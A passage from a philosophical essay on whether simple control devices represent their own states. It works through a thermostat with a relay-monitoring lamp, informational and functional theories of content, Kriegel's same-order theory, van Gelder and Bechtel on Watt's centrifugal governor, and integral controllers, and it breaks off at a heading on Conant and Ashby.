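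The lever has more in common with David Armstrong's account of introspection. In *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong calls introspection "a self-scanning process in the brain". On his account, one brain process registers another, much as perception registers events outside the body, and the registering can be mistaken, as when someone takes their own fear for anger. A further process may scan the scanner, but because the brain is finite, the series must end with a scanner that nothing scans. Armstrong writes that a mental state can't be aware of itself "any more than a man can eat himself up", and so rejects the identity version of the same-order theory.

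Armstrong considers a person who presses a button to turn on a red light when, and only when, they are angry. He thinks this shows that they can sort the occasions when they are angry from the others, but not that they are aware of them as occasions of anger. For that, they must also be able to tell angry behaviour from other behaviour, in themselves and in others. They must also connect the occasions with the behaviour, for instance by putting their head in cold water to prevent an outburst.

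The two-sensor thermostat does not meet this standard. Its timer acts to stop the effects of a closed relay, but the device does not register those effects, such as a hot radiator, so it cannot connect them with the relay. An engineer could supply the connection by adding a third sensor on the radiator and a circuit that compares its signal with the relay sensor's. Armstrong's extra conditions are harder to meet than the liberal criteria, but a fairly simple machine could partly meet them.

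Armstrong thought minds need an introspective scanner because purposeful activity, including thinking, needs feedback. He argued that someone multiplying two numbers in their head must know what stage they have reached to choose the next step. Stoljar, in *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness*, replies that this confuses two kinds of sensitivity to information. My desire for a drink normally goes away when I learn that I have a drink, and I don't also need to be aware of having learned it. Likewise, each step in mental arithmetic depends on the result of the last, but the person is thinking about numbers, not about their own mind.

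Armstrong saw a difficulty in the fact that people sometimes solve problems in their sleep. He answered that they are aware of their thoughts at the time but not aware of being aware. Stoljar finds this answer implausible.

Thermostats support Stoljar's view. A thermostat with a relay and no second sensor will open and close the relay at the right times for years. Adding the lever lets it deal with welded contacts, but the timer may respond to the relay just as the strip responds to the room, except that the plant is now inside the case. So if a system regulates one of its own states, that doesn't show that it represents the state, and something other than regulation has to make the lamp about the relay.

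### Is the lamp about the relay or the room?

The relay normally closes because the room is cold, so the lamp varies with both the relay and the room's temperature. Suppose the closed relay represents the room as cold. The lamp is then a metarepresentation if it represents the relay, but an ordinary representation, caused partly by another representation, if it represents the room. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that statistical dependence alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

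Their targets are recent descendants of Dretske's early theory, which required a signal to make the thing it signals certain. Almost nothing in nature meets that requirement. The newer theories compare probabilities instead, so a state can represent something that is sometimes absent. Sebastián and Artiga concentrate on a theory proposed by Marius Usher in 2001. In their formulation, a state R represents S if and only if R meets two conditions:

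- Forward condition: P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every alternative S′. Of all the things that might bring R about, S makes R most probable.
- Backward condition: P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′ in the system. Of all the system's representations, R makes S most probable.

Suppose somebody checks the thermostat and its lamp at 200 moments during a winter, and the room is cold at 100 of them. The relay is closed at 95 of the cold moments and at 5 of the warm ones, and the lamp matches the relay 99 times in 100. The probability that the lamp is lit is then 0.99 given a closed relay and about 0.94 given a cold room. It is lower for the cold room because the room affects the lamp only through the relay, which is sometimes open when the room is cold. The forward condition therefore selects the relay. The backward condition does too, as long as no other signal in the device indicates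 the relay's state more reliably than the lamp does.

That looks like the right answer. But suppose the manufacturer also sells the device with the lamp marked "room cold", for people who want to know when to put on a jumper. The wiring and the probabilities are the same, so Usher's theory again implies that the lamp represents the relay, even though everyone uses it to find out about the room.

Sebastián and Artiga make the same point about vision. When someone watches a red ball move, one part of the visual system registers the colour and another the motion, and a later state combines them. The later state surely represents a moving red object. But the ball affects it only through the colour and motion states. The data processing inequality implies that the last state in such a causal chain carries at least as much information about the middle one as about the first. The forward condition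 therefore gives no reason to say that the later state represents the ball rather than the colour and motion states. The backward condition doesn't help if, for example, the system has no other representations, or most red things move and most moving things are red. An ordinary perception of a ball would then count as a metarepresentation.

A defender might appeal to perceptual constancy. A red ball looks red in sunlight and in lamplight, although different early states register it, so perhaps the ball predicts the final perception better than any one of those states does. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the occurrence of one or another of those states predicts the perception at least as well as the ball does.

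They also argue in the opposite direction, that a genuine metarepresentation can count as a representation of the world. The belief that one is seeing red may need stronger evidence than merely seeing red, which would make the belief the better sign that something red is there and so satisfy the backward condition. For the forward condition, they add that another stimulus, which happens to accompany red things, can also trigger the belief directly. The belief may then correlate more reliably with red objects than with the experience of seeing red.

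The engineer can do both things to the lamp. A five-minute delay prevents it from lighting when a draught briefly closes the relay. Condensation, which forms when the room is cold, sometimes shorts the lamp's circuit and lights it while the relay is open. Suppose the relay is now closed at 90 of the 100 cold moments and 20 of the warm ones. The lamp is lit at 95 cold moments and 2 warm ones, and the relay is closed at 88 of those 97 moments.

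| Probability | Original lamp | Delay and condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit, given relay closed | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Lamp lit, given room cold | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Room cold, given lamp lit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Room cold, given relay closed | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The lamp now meets both conditions for representing the cold room, provided the strip, which also gives false readings in a draught, is no better a sign of cold than the relay. It is hard to believe that damp in the wiring could change what the lamp represents. Sebastián and Artiga admit that the example needs unusual circumstances, but they object that a theory of content shouldn't make content depend on such circumstances at all.

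Chris Eliasmith, who holds a similar theory, anticipated part of the problem and added a rule that a state cannot represent anything to which it is computationally related. This would stop the perception of the ball from representing earlier visual states. Sebastián and Artiga object that the rule looks ad hoc and may be circular, because on some views we can't say what a system is computing until we know what its states represent. The rule also excludes too much. If no brain state can represent another that it is computationally related to, higher-order theories of consciousness are false by definition, and no design could make the lamp represent the relay.

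Adding function works better. When the relay welds shut in a hot room, the lamp stays lit. A lamp whose function is to indicate the relay is then working properly, while one whose function is to indicate a cold room is wrong, so the two products differ even though their wiring is identical. Sebastián and Artiga think function is promising but foresee two difficulties. The first is explaining why the function is to indicate one link in the causal chain and not another. The second is that if a theory of function can explain this by itself, the statistics may no longer matter.

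In this thermostat, the timer gives the signal a function that doesn't depend on its label. The timer is there to deal with a relay that stays closed too long, so cutting off the heating makes sense only if the signal is about the relay, since a room that has been cold for two hours still needs heat. Function therefore does repair the account in this case, but, as Sebastián and Artiga predicted, only by making what the timer needs matter more than which probability is highest. (The same choice will come up with prediction errors in the brain, which some philosophers regard as metarepresentations.) The timer's function still comes from an engineer, so this repair won't satisfy anyone who requires non-derivative content.

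### From two parts to one state

If the lamp represents the relay, the thermostat has the structure that Kriegel describes in his later versions of the same-order theory. On one of these versions, a mental state is conscious if and only if it has two parts, one of which appropriately represents the other. "Relay closed and lamp lit" can be treated as a single state of the thermostat, with the lamp as the part that represents the relay. The relay causes the lamp to light, so nothing has to cause itself.

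Kriegel thinks this version barely differs from the higher-order theory it was supposed to replace, since anyone can take two separate states and call the pair one state. He therefore distinguishes a sum from a complex. A sum exists as long as its parts do, whereas a complex also needs them to be connected in a certain way. A molecule is a complex because separating its atoms destroys it, even though every atom remains. On the integrated version of the theory, a conscious state is a complex.

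Integration helps explain a case that Charles Siewert imagined. People with blindsight can respond correctly to things they say they don't see. Siewert's blindsighter can also prompt herself to judge what is in front of her and to reflect on that judgement. She might then have an unconscious perception and a second-order judgement about it. Kriegel says the two form a sum but not an integrated complex, which would explain why the perception stays unconscious.

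In Kriegel's account, the lever joins the relay and the lamp into a complex only if the connection is necessary for the whole but not for either part. If someone unscrews the lever, the relay and the lamp are still there, but they no longer work as a monitored relay. Kriegel also expects integration to affect what the whole can do, and without the lever the timer would never start. So far, a mechanical linkage seems to count as the right kind of connection.

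However, Kriegel doesn't count the relation of representation itself as the connection. A state that stopped representing another would no longer be the same state, so losing that relation would destroy one of the parts. Whether the thermostat passes therefore depends on which theory of content one adopts. On a covariation account, the lamp represents the relay only because the lever connects them, so removing the lever destroys a part, and the pair is only a sum. On the function account, the lamp keeps the function of indicating the relay even without the lever, so both parts survive and the lever can count as integrating them.

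Kriegel would probably reject the lever on other grounds, because he requires a "psychologically real cognitive process of information integration". His examples are inferring that a wall is white and rectangular from two separate beliefs, and the brain combining the sight and sound of a car. He adds in a footnote that a process qualifies if it unifies two mental states or contents into a single one that encompasses and supersedes both. The metal lever doesn't do that, since it connects the relay and the lamp but leaves them as two separate things.

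But a cheap chip could read a thermometer and the relay, store one code meaning "cold and heating", erase the separate readings, and control both the heater and the timer from the code alone. A single state would then replace two and carry the content of both. If Kriegel still says no, the reason must be that the original readings were not mental. That may be true, but then using the word "cognitive" presupposes the difference between minds and thermostats, and integration does not help explain it.

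Kriegel also suggests that one part of a mental state might represent the whole state by representing the other part, as a picture of a cabinet's front door can represent the whole cabinet. The lamp would then represent the combined state of relay and lamp, including its own being lit, which would bring the thermostat closer to having a state about itself. Kriegel finds it unclear when representing a part amounts to representing the whole. The distinction seems to make no difference in the thermostat, because the timer would do the same thing whether the lamp represented the relay alone or the lamp as well.

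The thermostat also does not represent the relay as its own, just as the heated house did not represent its temperature as its own. If an electrician connected the timer to a neighbour's relay instead, the thermostat would cut its own power whenever the neighbour's heating ran for too long.

### The small network argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues raise an objection to higher-order theories that they call the small network argument, which is related to Shevlin's objection from simple machines. *Higher-order theories do just fine*, by Michel and Lau, restates it as a dilemma about the word "thought". If the word has its everyday meaning, it is unclear how to apply the theory to systems unlike us. If a higher-order thought is any two-stage computation, then a network of a few nodes could be conscious, and the relay and lamp are about as small as a two-stage system can get.

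Michel and Lau answer that neither of the theories they consider is so permissive. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts must involve concepts, which they doubt that small networks have. Their own perceptual reality monitoring theory asks for a mechanism that does three things:

- It distinguishes sensory activity that the system generated itself from activity that something outside triggered.
- It distinguishes meaningful sensory signals from noise.
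- It sends its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

The two-sensor thermostat doesn't do all this, but crude versions of the first two abilities would be easy to add. The five-minute delay already filters out some noise, and a test button could close the relay and set a marker, so that the device treated a test differently from a real call for heat. Michel and Lau would say that their theory concerns predictive sensory systems and that the thermostat isn't one, but they don't say how sophisticated the mechanism has to be. They call the link to belief and decision the most important requirement, and it is also the one that most clearly excludes the thermostat.

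This is a good defence of their theory of consciousness, but it is less useful as a criterion for self-representation, because the requirement that excludes the thermostat is about what happens to the monitoring signal afterwards. Someone could accept the whole defence and still think the lamp represents the relay. Michel and Lau also ask whether the small network argument is a problem for other theories, such as attention schema theory, since relatively simple artificial networks might perform the functions those theories describe.

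### What a self-monitor cannot find out

Adding sensors would let the thermostat monitor more of itself, but there may be a limit to how much it can monitor. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove a theorem about that limit in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They use "representation" to mean only a description encoded as classical data, a definition loose enough to cover the lamp.

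They assume a finite system and a finite environment that interact weakly enough for each to have a definite state of its own, which in quantum terms means the two are not entangled. Any information that passes between them must then fit into a limited number of bits at their boundary. For the system to get anything meaningful from those bits, some physical part of it must serve as a standard of comparison, as a metre stick does when someone measures length. Fields and colleagues call this standard a quantum reference frame. They also argue that, in any case of interest, embodying such a standard takes more bits than the standard can read.

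The main step of the proof follows from that difference in size. A standard that reads ten bits but takes fifty to embody cannot determine how many degrees of freedom it has, so it cannot determine how it would respond to every possible input. It can't determine this for another standard in the same system either, because it doesn't have access to all of that standard's inputs. One component of a system therefore cannot determine the complete behaviour of another, and a further component added to monitor them both could not do so either. For Fields and colleagues, a self-model is one component's model of another.

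The lever transmits one bit, up or down. No circuit could determine from that bit that the relay depends on a metal strip, or that the strip switches at 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Two hours of "down" might mean a very cold day, welded contacts or a jammed lever. The two-hour limit is the engineer's guess about which of these is likely, and the thermostat cannot test it. A second lever could check the first, but nothing would check the second, as with Armstrong's unscanned scanner.

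Fields and colleagues give an example much like the lamp, in which a simple switch changes a neural network between training and ordinary use. An engineer could add a component that signals each change, but this would not give the switch any new representations. Sending the signal to the network wouldn't help either, they argue, because the network would receive a constant value within each mode. An outside observer would learn something from the signal, as a householder does from the lamp.

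The theorem leaves room for partial self-representation. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have models of themselves, and that one component can use a model of another to influence it. But they conclude that a system cannot build or test such a model purely from its own observations, and cannot make it complete. None of the five liberal criteria requires completeness, and it would be strange to require it, since a fuel gauge represents the fuel without representing the shape of the tank.

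But they go too far in concluding that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". To confabulate is to make something up, and an account can be incomplete without being made up. The original lamp gives very little information about the thermostat, but it matches the relay 99 times in 100 because the relay's arm moves the lever.

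## The centrifugal governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor adjusts a steam engine continuously, whereas both thermostats switch a heater on or off. Philosophers have disagreed since 1995 about whether any part of the governor represents anything.

Steam engines drove machines such as looms, which had to run at a steady speed. But an engine slows down when it has to drive more looms, and speeds up when it drives fewer. A worker could correct for these changes by adjusting the steam valve, but might react too slowly. Watt solved the problem with a mechanism that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two arms with heavy metal balls at their ends hang from hinges on the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs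 too slowly, the arms drop and the linkage opens the valve. The engine is the plant, its speed is the regulated variable and the governor is the controller.

### The arms' equation of motion

Timothy van Gelder brought the governor to the attention of philosophers of mind in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He described the arms with this equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

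Here θ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, θ′ is its rate of change, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine turns at speed ω and, through gearing with ratio n, turns the spindle at speed nω. The arms have length l, g is the strength of gravity, and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term on the right comes from the spinning, which throws the balls outwards, the second from gravity, which pulls them back, and the third from friction, which lets the arms settle instead of swinging for ever.

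Once the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, so the first two terms must cancel. If the arms have swung out at all, it follows that

cos θ = g / (l × (nω)²)

Suppose the arms are 0.3 m long and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, or about 67 revolutions per minute. Then cos θ is 9.81 / (0.3 × 49), or 0.667, and the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second, cos θ is 0.511 and they settle at about 59 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang straight down. Above that limit, each steady speed has its own angle.

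This is no longer true while the arms are moving. Suppose the engine loses some of its load, and the spindle speeds up from 7 to 8 radians per second before the arms can respond. The arms are still at 48 degrees, the angle where they settle at 7 radians per second, but they are accelerating outwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared.

Friction also makes it impossible to tell the spindle's speed from the arm angle alone. Suppose the friction constant r is 4 per second and the arms are at 53 degrees. If the arms are at rest, the spindle is turning at 7.4 radians per second. If they are rising through 53 degrees at a steady 1 radian per second, it is turning at 7.9 radians per second, and if they are falling at the same rate, it is turning at 6.8.

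### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder wanted to show that a mind might work without representations. Many cognitive scientists compared the mind to a digital computer. He thought the governor was a better model, although he did not claim that it was a mind.

To show the difference, he imagined a computational governor. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, work out how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Such a device would probably have a separate part for each task, and the parts would pass figures to one another. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms rise, the valve closes and the engine slows at the same time.

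Van Gelder called it misleading to think, as many people do at first, that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed and that this is how the governor controls it. He was willing to count as a representation any state that stands in for something else, under some general scheme, and thereby lets a system behave appropriately towards it, but he argued that the angle does not do this.

One of his arguments was that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation of how the governor works. Standard explanations describe spindles, arms and valves, and never mention representations. He also argued that a mere correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not make one a representation of the other, and that the two correlate only at equilibrium. Whenever the speed changes, the angle lags behind it, yet the arms are already moving the valve.

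Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. The engine's speed affects how the arms' angle changes, and the angle, through the valve, affects how the speed changes. He thought this relationship was too subtle and complex to describe as one thing standing for another, and concluded that representation was "the wrong sort of conceptual tool." He thought the right tool was a pair of linked differential equations, one for the arms and one for the engine.

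### Bechtel's reply that the angle stands in for the speed

The best-known reply comes from Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his account, representation involves a thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state to act. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the angle of the arms and the steam valve. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into an angle, which a linkage passes to the valve.

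Bechtel points out that van Gelder himself explains the governor by describing the arms rising as the speed increases and closing the valve as they do. In Bechtel's view, this already treats the arms as a stand-in for the speed, and people leave out the word "represents" only because the connection is so easy to see. The first thing to explain to someone who didn't understand the governor would be how the arms register the speed.

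This answers the objection that engineers don't use the word "representation". It is harder to settle whether they need the idea, because "the speed raises the arms and the arms close the valve" is a complete causal explanation. Bechtel's description adds why the arms are there, which helps most when something breaks. If the drive between the flywheel and the spindle snaps, the spindle stops, the arms drop as they would if the engine were slow, and the valve opens wide while the engine races. Bechtel can say that the arms misrepresent the engine as slow and that this error opens the valve. The equations predict the same events, but they describe both the broken governor and the working one simply as systems that obey physical laws.

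Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that correlation is not enough for representation, which is why his account includes a user. He does not think the lag rules out representation. He takes from Ruth Millikan the example of a radiation leak detector that never encounters a leak, so all its alarms are false. The alarms still represent leaks, because the people who rely on the detector use them to learn of leaks. If a signal that has never been correct can represent something, so can one that is slightly late. This is a reasonable answer, since a car's speedometer also lags when the driver brakes but still represents the car's speed.

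Bechtel's only comment on the mutual influence between arms and engine is that something can stand in for a thing it is coupled to, and can help cause a response that changes that thing. A further argument for his view is that a driver who watches the speedometer and adjusts the pedal is in the same kind of loop. The car's speed affects the driver's belief about it, and the belief affects the speed, but the belief is still about the speed. The two influences can also be separated. If a mechanic disconnects the linkage from the valve, the arms still follow the engine's speed, but the speed no longer responds to the arms. Van Gelder's equation for the arms describes just the engine's influence on them, taking the engine's speed as given.

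Van Gelder's argument would also exclude too many cases of self-representation. Someone who notices that they are breathing too fast and slows down has a state that depends on their breathing and also changes it. Any system that uses information about itself to change itself contains this kind of mutual influence. If mutual influence ruled out representation, no creature could represent one of its own states while controlling it.

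Bechtel later came close to reversing van Gelder's point. In *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (2011), he proposes that representations belong in control systems, and that every control system needs them. A controller may work for a while without current information from its plant (the decoupled use that forward models make possible), but Bechtel says it does not represent the plant if the plant never affects it, which makes some coupling necessary for representation.

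### What representation adds to the equations

Anthony Chemero put van Gelder's worry about explanation in a more careful form. As Bechtel reports, Chemero accepted that people could legitimately call the angle a representation and even offered a definition that the governor seems to meet. On this definition, a state represents if it meets three conditions:

- It stands between a producer and a user that fit each other.
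- Its function is to adapt the user to some circumstance, even when that circumstance does not obtain.
- It belongs to a range of states that correspond to a range of circumstances.

The spindle produces the arm angle and the valve uses it. The angle's function is to adjust the valve to suit the engine's speed, and larger angles go with higher speeds. But Chemero asked what describing the angle as a representation achieves. The equations used to predict the governor's behavior have no term for content.

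Nielsen replied by rearranging van Gelder's equation to give the speed of the spindle in terms of the motion of the arms:

nω = √[(θ″ + (g/l) sin θ + rθ′) / (cos θ sin θ)]

With this formula, anyone who knows the angle of the arms, its rate of change and its acceleration can work out the speed at any moment, whether or not the arms have settled. In the earlier example, an angle of 48 degrees with no movement yet and an acceleration of 7.5 gives the correct speed of 8 radians per second. Nielsen concluded that van Gelder had found a mismatch with the speed only because he looked at the angle alone, which is ambiguous. Bechtel finds this a compelling answer to Chemero, because it means that the equation people use to predict the governor's behavior also describes what the arms represent.

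The formula answers the complaint about correlation, but it is a weaker answer to Chemero. If the representational account is the old equation rearranged, the two accounts are not rivals, but Chemero can still say that the old equation was enough. It is also too easy to rearrange equations. Someone who knew the speed and the arms' motion could use the same equation to calculate the strength of gravity, and nobody thinks the arms represent gravity.

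Bechtel would say that the difference lies in the user, since the valve uses information about speed and not about gravity. But the valve doesn't use everything in Nielsen's formula either. The linkage is rigid, so at 53 degrees the valve is open by the same amount whether the arms are rising, falling or still. Bechtel correctly notes that the valve closes while the arms rise and opens while they fall, but this happens only because the valve's position follows the angle. The complete motion of the arms matches the speed exactly, but the angle, which alone sets the steam supply, matches it only at equilibrium. A defender of Bechtel should probably say that the angle represents the speed roughly and with a delay. That was good enough for Watt's purposes, although in later, more powerful engines the delay could make the speed oscillate indefinitely.

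Some critics accept that it helps people to think of the arms as standing in for the speed but deny that the governor itself contains any representation. Bechtel replies that the relations he relies on are in the machine, since the arms respond to the speed and the valve responds to the arms whether or not anybody is trying to understand the governor. He is right about that, but the critics deny only that these relations amount to representation.

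### Two notions of representation

Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks van Gelder and Bechtel most likely disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. He quotes Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard, who complained in 2003 that cognitive science could no longer tolerate core concepts that let experts disagree so completely about such a simple machine.

Tonneau is at least partly right. Bechtel and van Gelder both start from the idea of one thing standing in for another, so they are not simply discussing different things. But Bechtel thinks that carrying information to a user is enough for standing in, while van Gelder expects representation to play a larger part in an explanation. They agree about how the governor works, so no further fact about it would settle which of them is right.

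Tonneau was reviewing William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered*, which tries to settle what counts as a representation by asking what a representation must do. Ramsey compares representations to pumps. If a biologist called a structure a pump but explained that all it did was absorb a chemical, people would object that it was a sponge. In the same way, a state that merely responds to something and passes the effect on isn't a representation, even if a designer put it there to do so. Gunsmiths include a firing pin to connect the trigger to the shot, but the pin doesn't represent the pulling of the trigger.

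The governor's arms differ from a firing pin in that they take a range of angles for a range of speeds, while the pin either strikes or doesn't. Both control a source of energy that is not their own, since the pin sets off the powder. Chemero's condition about a range of corresponding states would exclude the pin and keep the arms. It would also keep a car's accelerator cable, which pulls the throttle further the harder the driver presses, though few people would say that the cable represents the driver's foot. Bechtel could accept that it does. Otherwise, he needs a further condition to separate the arms from the cable, and it is hard to see what it would be.

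### What the governor regulates when the load changes

Weinberger (2025) shows in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the governor does not keep the engine's speed constant, and that it couldn't work if it did. Participants in the dispute have so far assumed that the governor does keep the speed constant.

Suppose an engine drives ten looms and settles with the spindle at 8 radians per second and the arms at 59 degrees. If someone connects two more looms, the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve lets in more steam. If the spindle then returned to exactly 8 radians per second, the arms would return to 59 degrees and the valve to its old position, which admits only enough steam for ten looms. The arms must stay lower to supply twelve looms, and they do so only if the engine runs more slowly. A good governor keeps this difference in speed small. At 7.9 radians per second the arms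 settle about one degree lower, and if that degree opens the valve far enough to supply twelve looms, the engine loses little more than 1 per cent of its speed.

In Weinberger's simple equation for the engine, inertia times acceleration equals the turning force from the steam minus the opposing turning force from the load. The speed can hold steady only when the two forces are equal. In the long run, therefore, the load determines how much steam the engine gets, and the speed settles at whatever value opens the valve enough to supply that amount.

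He compares the engine to a bath with the tap running and the plug out. The deeper the water, the faster it drains, so the level settles where the outflow equals the inflow. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the level then falls until the outflow returns to what it was. In the long run only the tap determines the outflow, just as only the load determines the supply of steam. Both results require one quantity to be free to change. If a second motor held the engine at a fixed speed, the arms would never move and the supply of steam would no longer change with the load.

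On this view, the governor mainly matches the supply of steam to the demand, and its fairly steady speed is part of how it does so. Weinberger doesn't present the idea as new, and the engineering textbook *Theory of Machines and Mechanisms, Third Edition* also describes governors as intended to balance the energy supplied to a machine against its load. He argues that this purpose had not been connected to the mathematics, which usually includes a symbol for the "desired" speed. No part of the governor corresponds to that symbol. The engine settles at a speed that varies with the load, and the symbol stands for whatever that speed turns out to be. Weinberger thinks physiologists can learn from this, because body temperature and blood pressure also shift with the body's activity rather than returning to one fixed value.

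Unlike the thermostat, which has a dial for its set point, the governor has no set point inside it. The angle of its arms is not an error signal either, because it depends on the speed, not on the difference between the speed and a desired value.

Weinberger's analysis also suggests that if the governor is meant to match steam to load, the angle of the arms may represent the load rather than the engine's speed. The load comes from the looms, which are outside the engine, so the engine would have no representation of itself. When the boiler pressure is constant and the arms have settled, each load corresponds to one speed, so the angle fits both interpretations.

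When the fire burns low, the angle of the arms can no longer be read as a sign of both speed and load. The looms are the same, but each opening of the valve now delivers less force, so the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens wider to make up for the weaker steam. The angle is still a correct sign of the speed but a wrong sign of the load, which has not changed. The valve has still done what it should, because it needed to respond to a shortage of steam, whatever the cause, and a falling speed is a good sign of one. This favours Bechtel's view that the arms stand in for the speed, though the angle also works as a command. As Weinberger notes, it is both the sensor and the part that adjusts the valve.

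### Does the engine represent its own speed?

If Bechtel is right and the governor is part of the engine, the engine has a part that represents the engine's own speed and helps to correct it. This result depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as it did for the heated house. But here it is natural to count the governor as part of the engine, because the flywheel drives the governor, the governor works the engine's valve, and the engine and governor were built to run together.

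The engine meets the first three liberal criteria. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed, at least above the point where the arms begin to lift. The speed causes the angle, which indicates the speed accurately once the arms have settled. Watt added the arms because they register the speed in a form that the valve can use.

It is less clear whether the engine uses the signal to correct error. The governor opposes every change in speed, but it doesn't fully undo the change caused by a new load, and the target speed exists only in the plans of the people who run the mill. If the criterion requires a target inside the system, the engine fails. If the system only has to push a quantity back towards some range, the engine passes, but so does the bath. Containing a model of itself is the hardest of the five criteria for the engine to meet, because the angle corresponds to the speed,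 but no part of the governor corresponds to how steam and load change the speed.

The bath is a problem for Bechtel's later account too. In 1998 he explained function through the history of selection or design, but by 2011 he held that history doesn't matter. On the later account, a state is a representation if it carries information inside a controller, which is a part that makes other parts respond to conditions inside or outside the system. The pressure at the bottom of a bath varies with the depth of the water and makes the outflow respond to that depth, which brings the depth back towards its settled value. Taken literally, the account implies that the pressure represents the depth, and so the bath represents its own state.

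Bechtel could answer that the pressure is not a separate part, as the arms are, since it is only the weight of the same water. But the bath could easily have a separate part, such as a branch that happened to lodge against the drain and lift as the water rose. He could also appeal to the branch's history and say that nobody put it there to do this. That answer works, but it gives up the advantage he claimed over Millikan, that one can recognise a representation without knowing where it came from.

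Anyone who denies that the engine represents itself therefore needs an argument. It is not enough to say that the engine is only a lump of iron, to cite van Gelder's point about mutual influence, or to suggest that the arms represent the load. Like the heated house, the engine lacks the essential self-representation that Kriegel's theory requires, but that is no reason to deny that one of its states is about another.

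On Ramsey's view, states that respond reliably to something and pass on the effect are not representations, so the governor's arms do not represent the engine's speed and the engine does not represent itself. Ramsey accepts that the same argument excludes the stretch sensors in human muscles and much of what neuroscientists call representation in the brain. He reserves the term mainly for models that share the structure of a problem and that a system uses in place of the real thing while solving it, as a rat might use an internal map of a maze. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's own reasoning casts doubt even on these models. A critic who adopts Ramsey's position can exclude the steam engine on principle, but cannot cite muscle sensors as evidence that people represent themselves, and has to look for human self-representation in something more like the rat's map.

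## Integral controllers and the claim that every good regulator has a model

Watt's governor lets an engine run slightly slower when it has more looms to drive. An integral controller removes this error by adding up its past errors and acting on the total. Control theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect controller must contain something like this total, which they call an internal model. Conant and Ashby made the broader claim that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. If every successful controller contains a model, then the last of the liberal criteria, containing a model of oneself, may be very easy to meet.

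### Two controllers for one room

Take a room on a day when it is 0 °C outside. Let x be the room's temperature, u the heating that a controller supplies, and d any other gain or loss of heat. If we measure time in hours and choose suitable units of heat, the temperature changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d

The term −x represents the heat that leaks out, which increases as the room warms. The set point is 20, and an open window makes d equal to −5.

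A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the present error. With a gain of 9, its rule is u = 9(20 − x), and the temperature settles at 17.5, where x′ is zero. The room stays 2.5 degrees too cold because the controller would supply no heat without an error, and it takes an error of 2.5 to produce the 22.5 units that hold the room at 17.5. A gain of 99 would bring the room to 19.75, but then a sensor fault of a tenth of a degree would change the heating by about ten units.

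An integral controller stores a number z, supplies z units of heat, and changes z at a rate that depends on the error:

u = z, z′ = 0.25(20 − x)

Suppose the window is shut, the room is at 20 and z is 20. When somebody opens the window, the room cools to about 16.3 over the next two hours. Meanwhile z rises, because the room is below 20. The extra heat then warms the room, and the temperature settles at exactly 20 with z at 25, which is the set point minus the disturbance. The error is now zero, so z stops changing, but the heating continues.

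Someone who knew about the window could have calculated the 25 and set the heater by hand. But if the room leaked 10 per cent more heat than they thought, it would settle at 18.2, whereas the integral controller would still bring it to 20 by raising z to 27. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes this difference as general. Feedback alone can make the final error small only if the gain is high, but adding the right internal component makes the error exactly zero with a moderate gain, even if the plant changes somewhat. The usual example of such a component is the integrator, the part that keeps the total. It supplies the "I" in PID control, a standard industrial method that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms.

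### What the stored 25 is about

The integrator's value, z, varies with the disturbance but may not represent it, because other changes can affect z in the same way. If the window lets out one more unit of heat, z settles one unit higher. But z also settles at 25 if the window is shut and the set point is 25, or if the window is shut and the walls leak a quarter more heat. z alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though someone who also knew the set point and the condition of the walls could work out the disturbance from it.

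By construction, the integrator's value, z, is always the total of past error signals, even before the room settles. Those signals belong to the controller, so this is the best case for saying that the integrator represents the controller itself. The value meets the covariation criterion because it equals the total of the past signals, and the causal criterion because those signals produced it.

However, the controller doesn't depend on z being a correct record of the past. Suppose an installer who knows about the open window sets z to 25 while the room is at 20. The controller keeps the room at 20 from the start, even though there were no earlier errors for z to record.

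The variable z does not represent the controller's present command either, because z is the command. The heater receives z, which is 25, and supplies 25 units. Saying that z represents itself would bring back Levine's problem that everything varies perfectly with itself.

On the function account, z is best understood as representing how much heat the room needs. The controller does its job only if z matches that need, and sometimes it doesn't. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, the room settles at 22 and z at 27, although 25 units would have held the room at 20. A weak heater causes a different kind of mismatch. If it can supply only 22 units, the room stays at 17 while the window is open, and z keeps climbing by 0.75 an hour. When somebody shuts the window, the room overheats until enough errors in the other direction have brought z down. (Engineers call this windup.) Throughout, z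 is still the correct total of past errors, but it no longer matches the heat the room needs.

The integrator probably represents a fact about the room and its surroundings. A theorem can show that a controller contains a model without showing that the controller models itself.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

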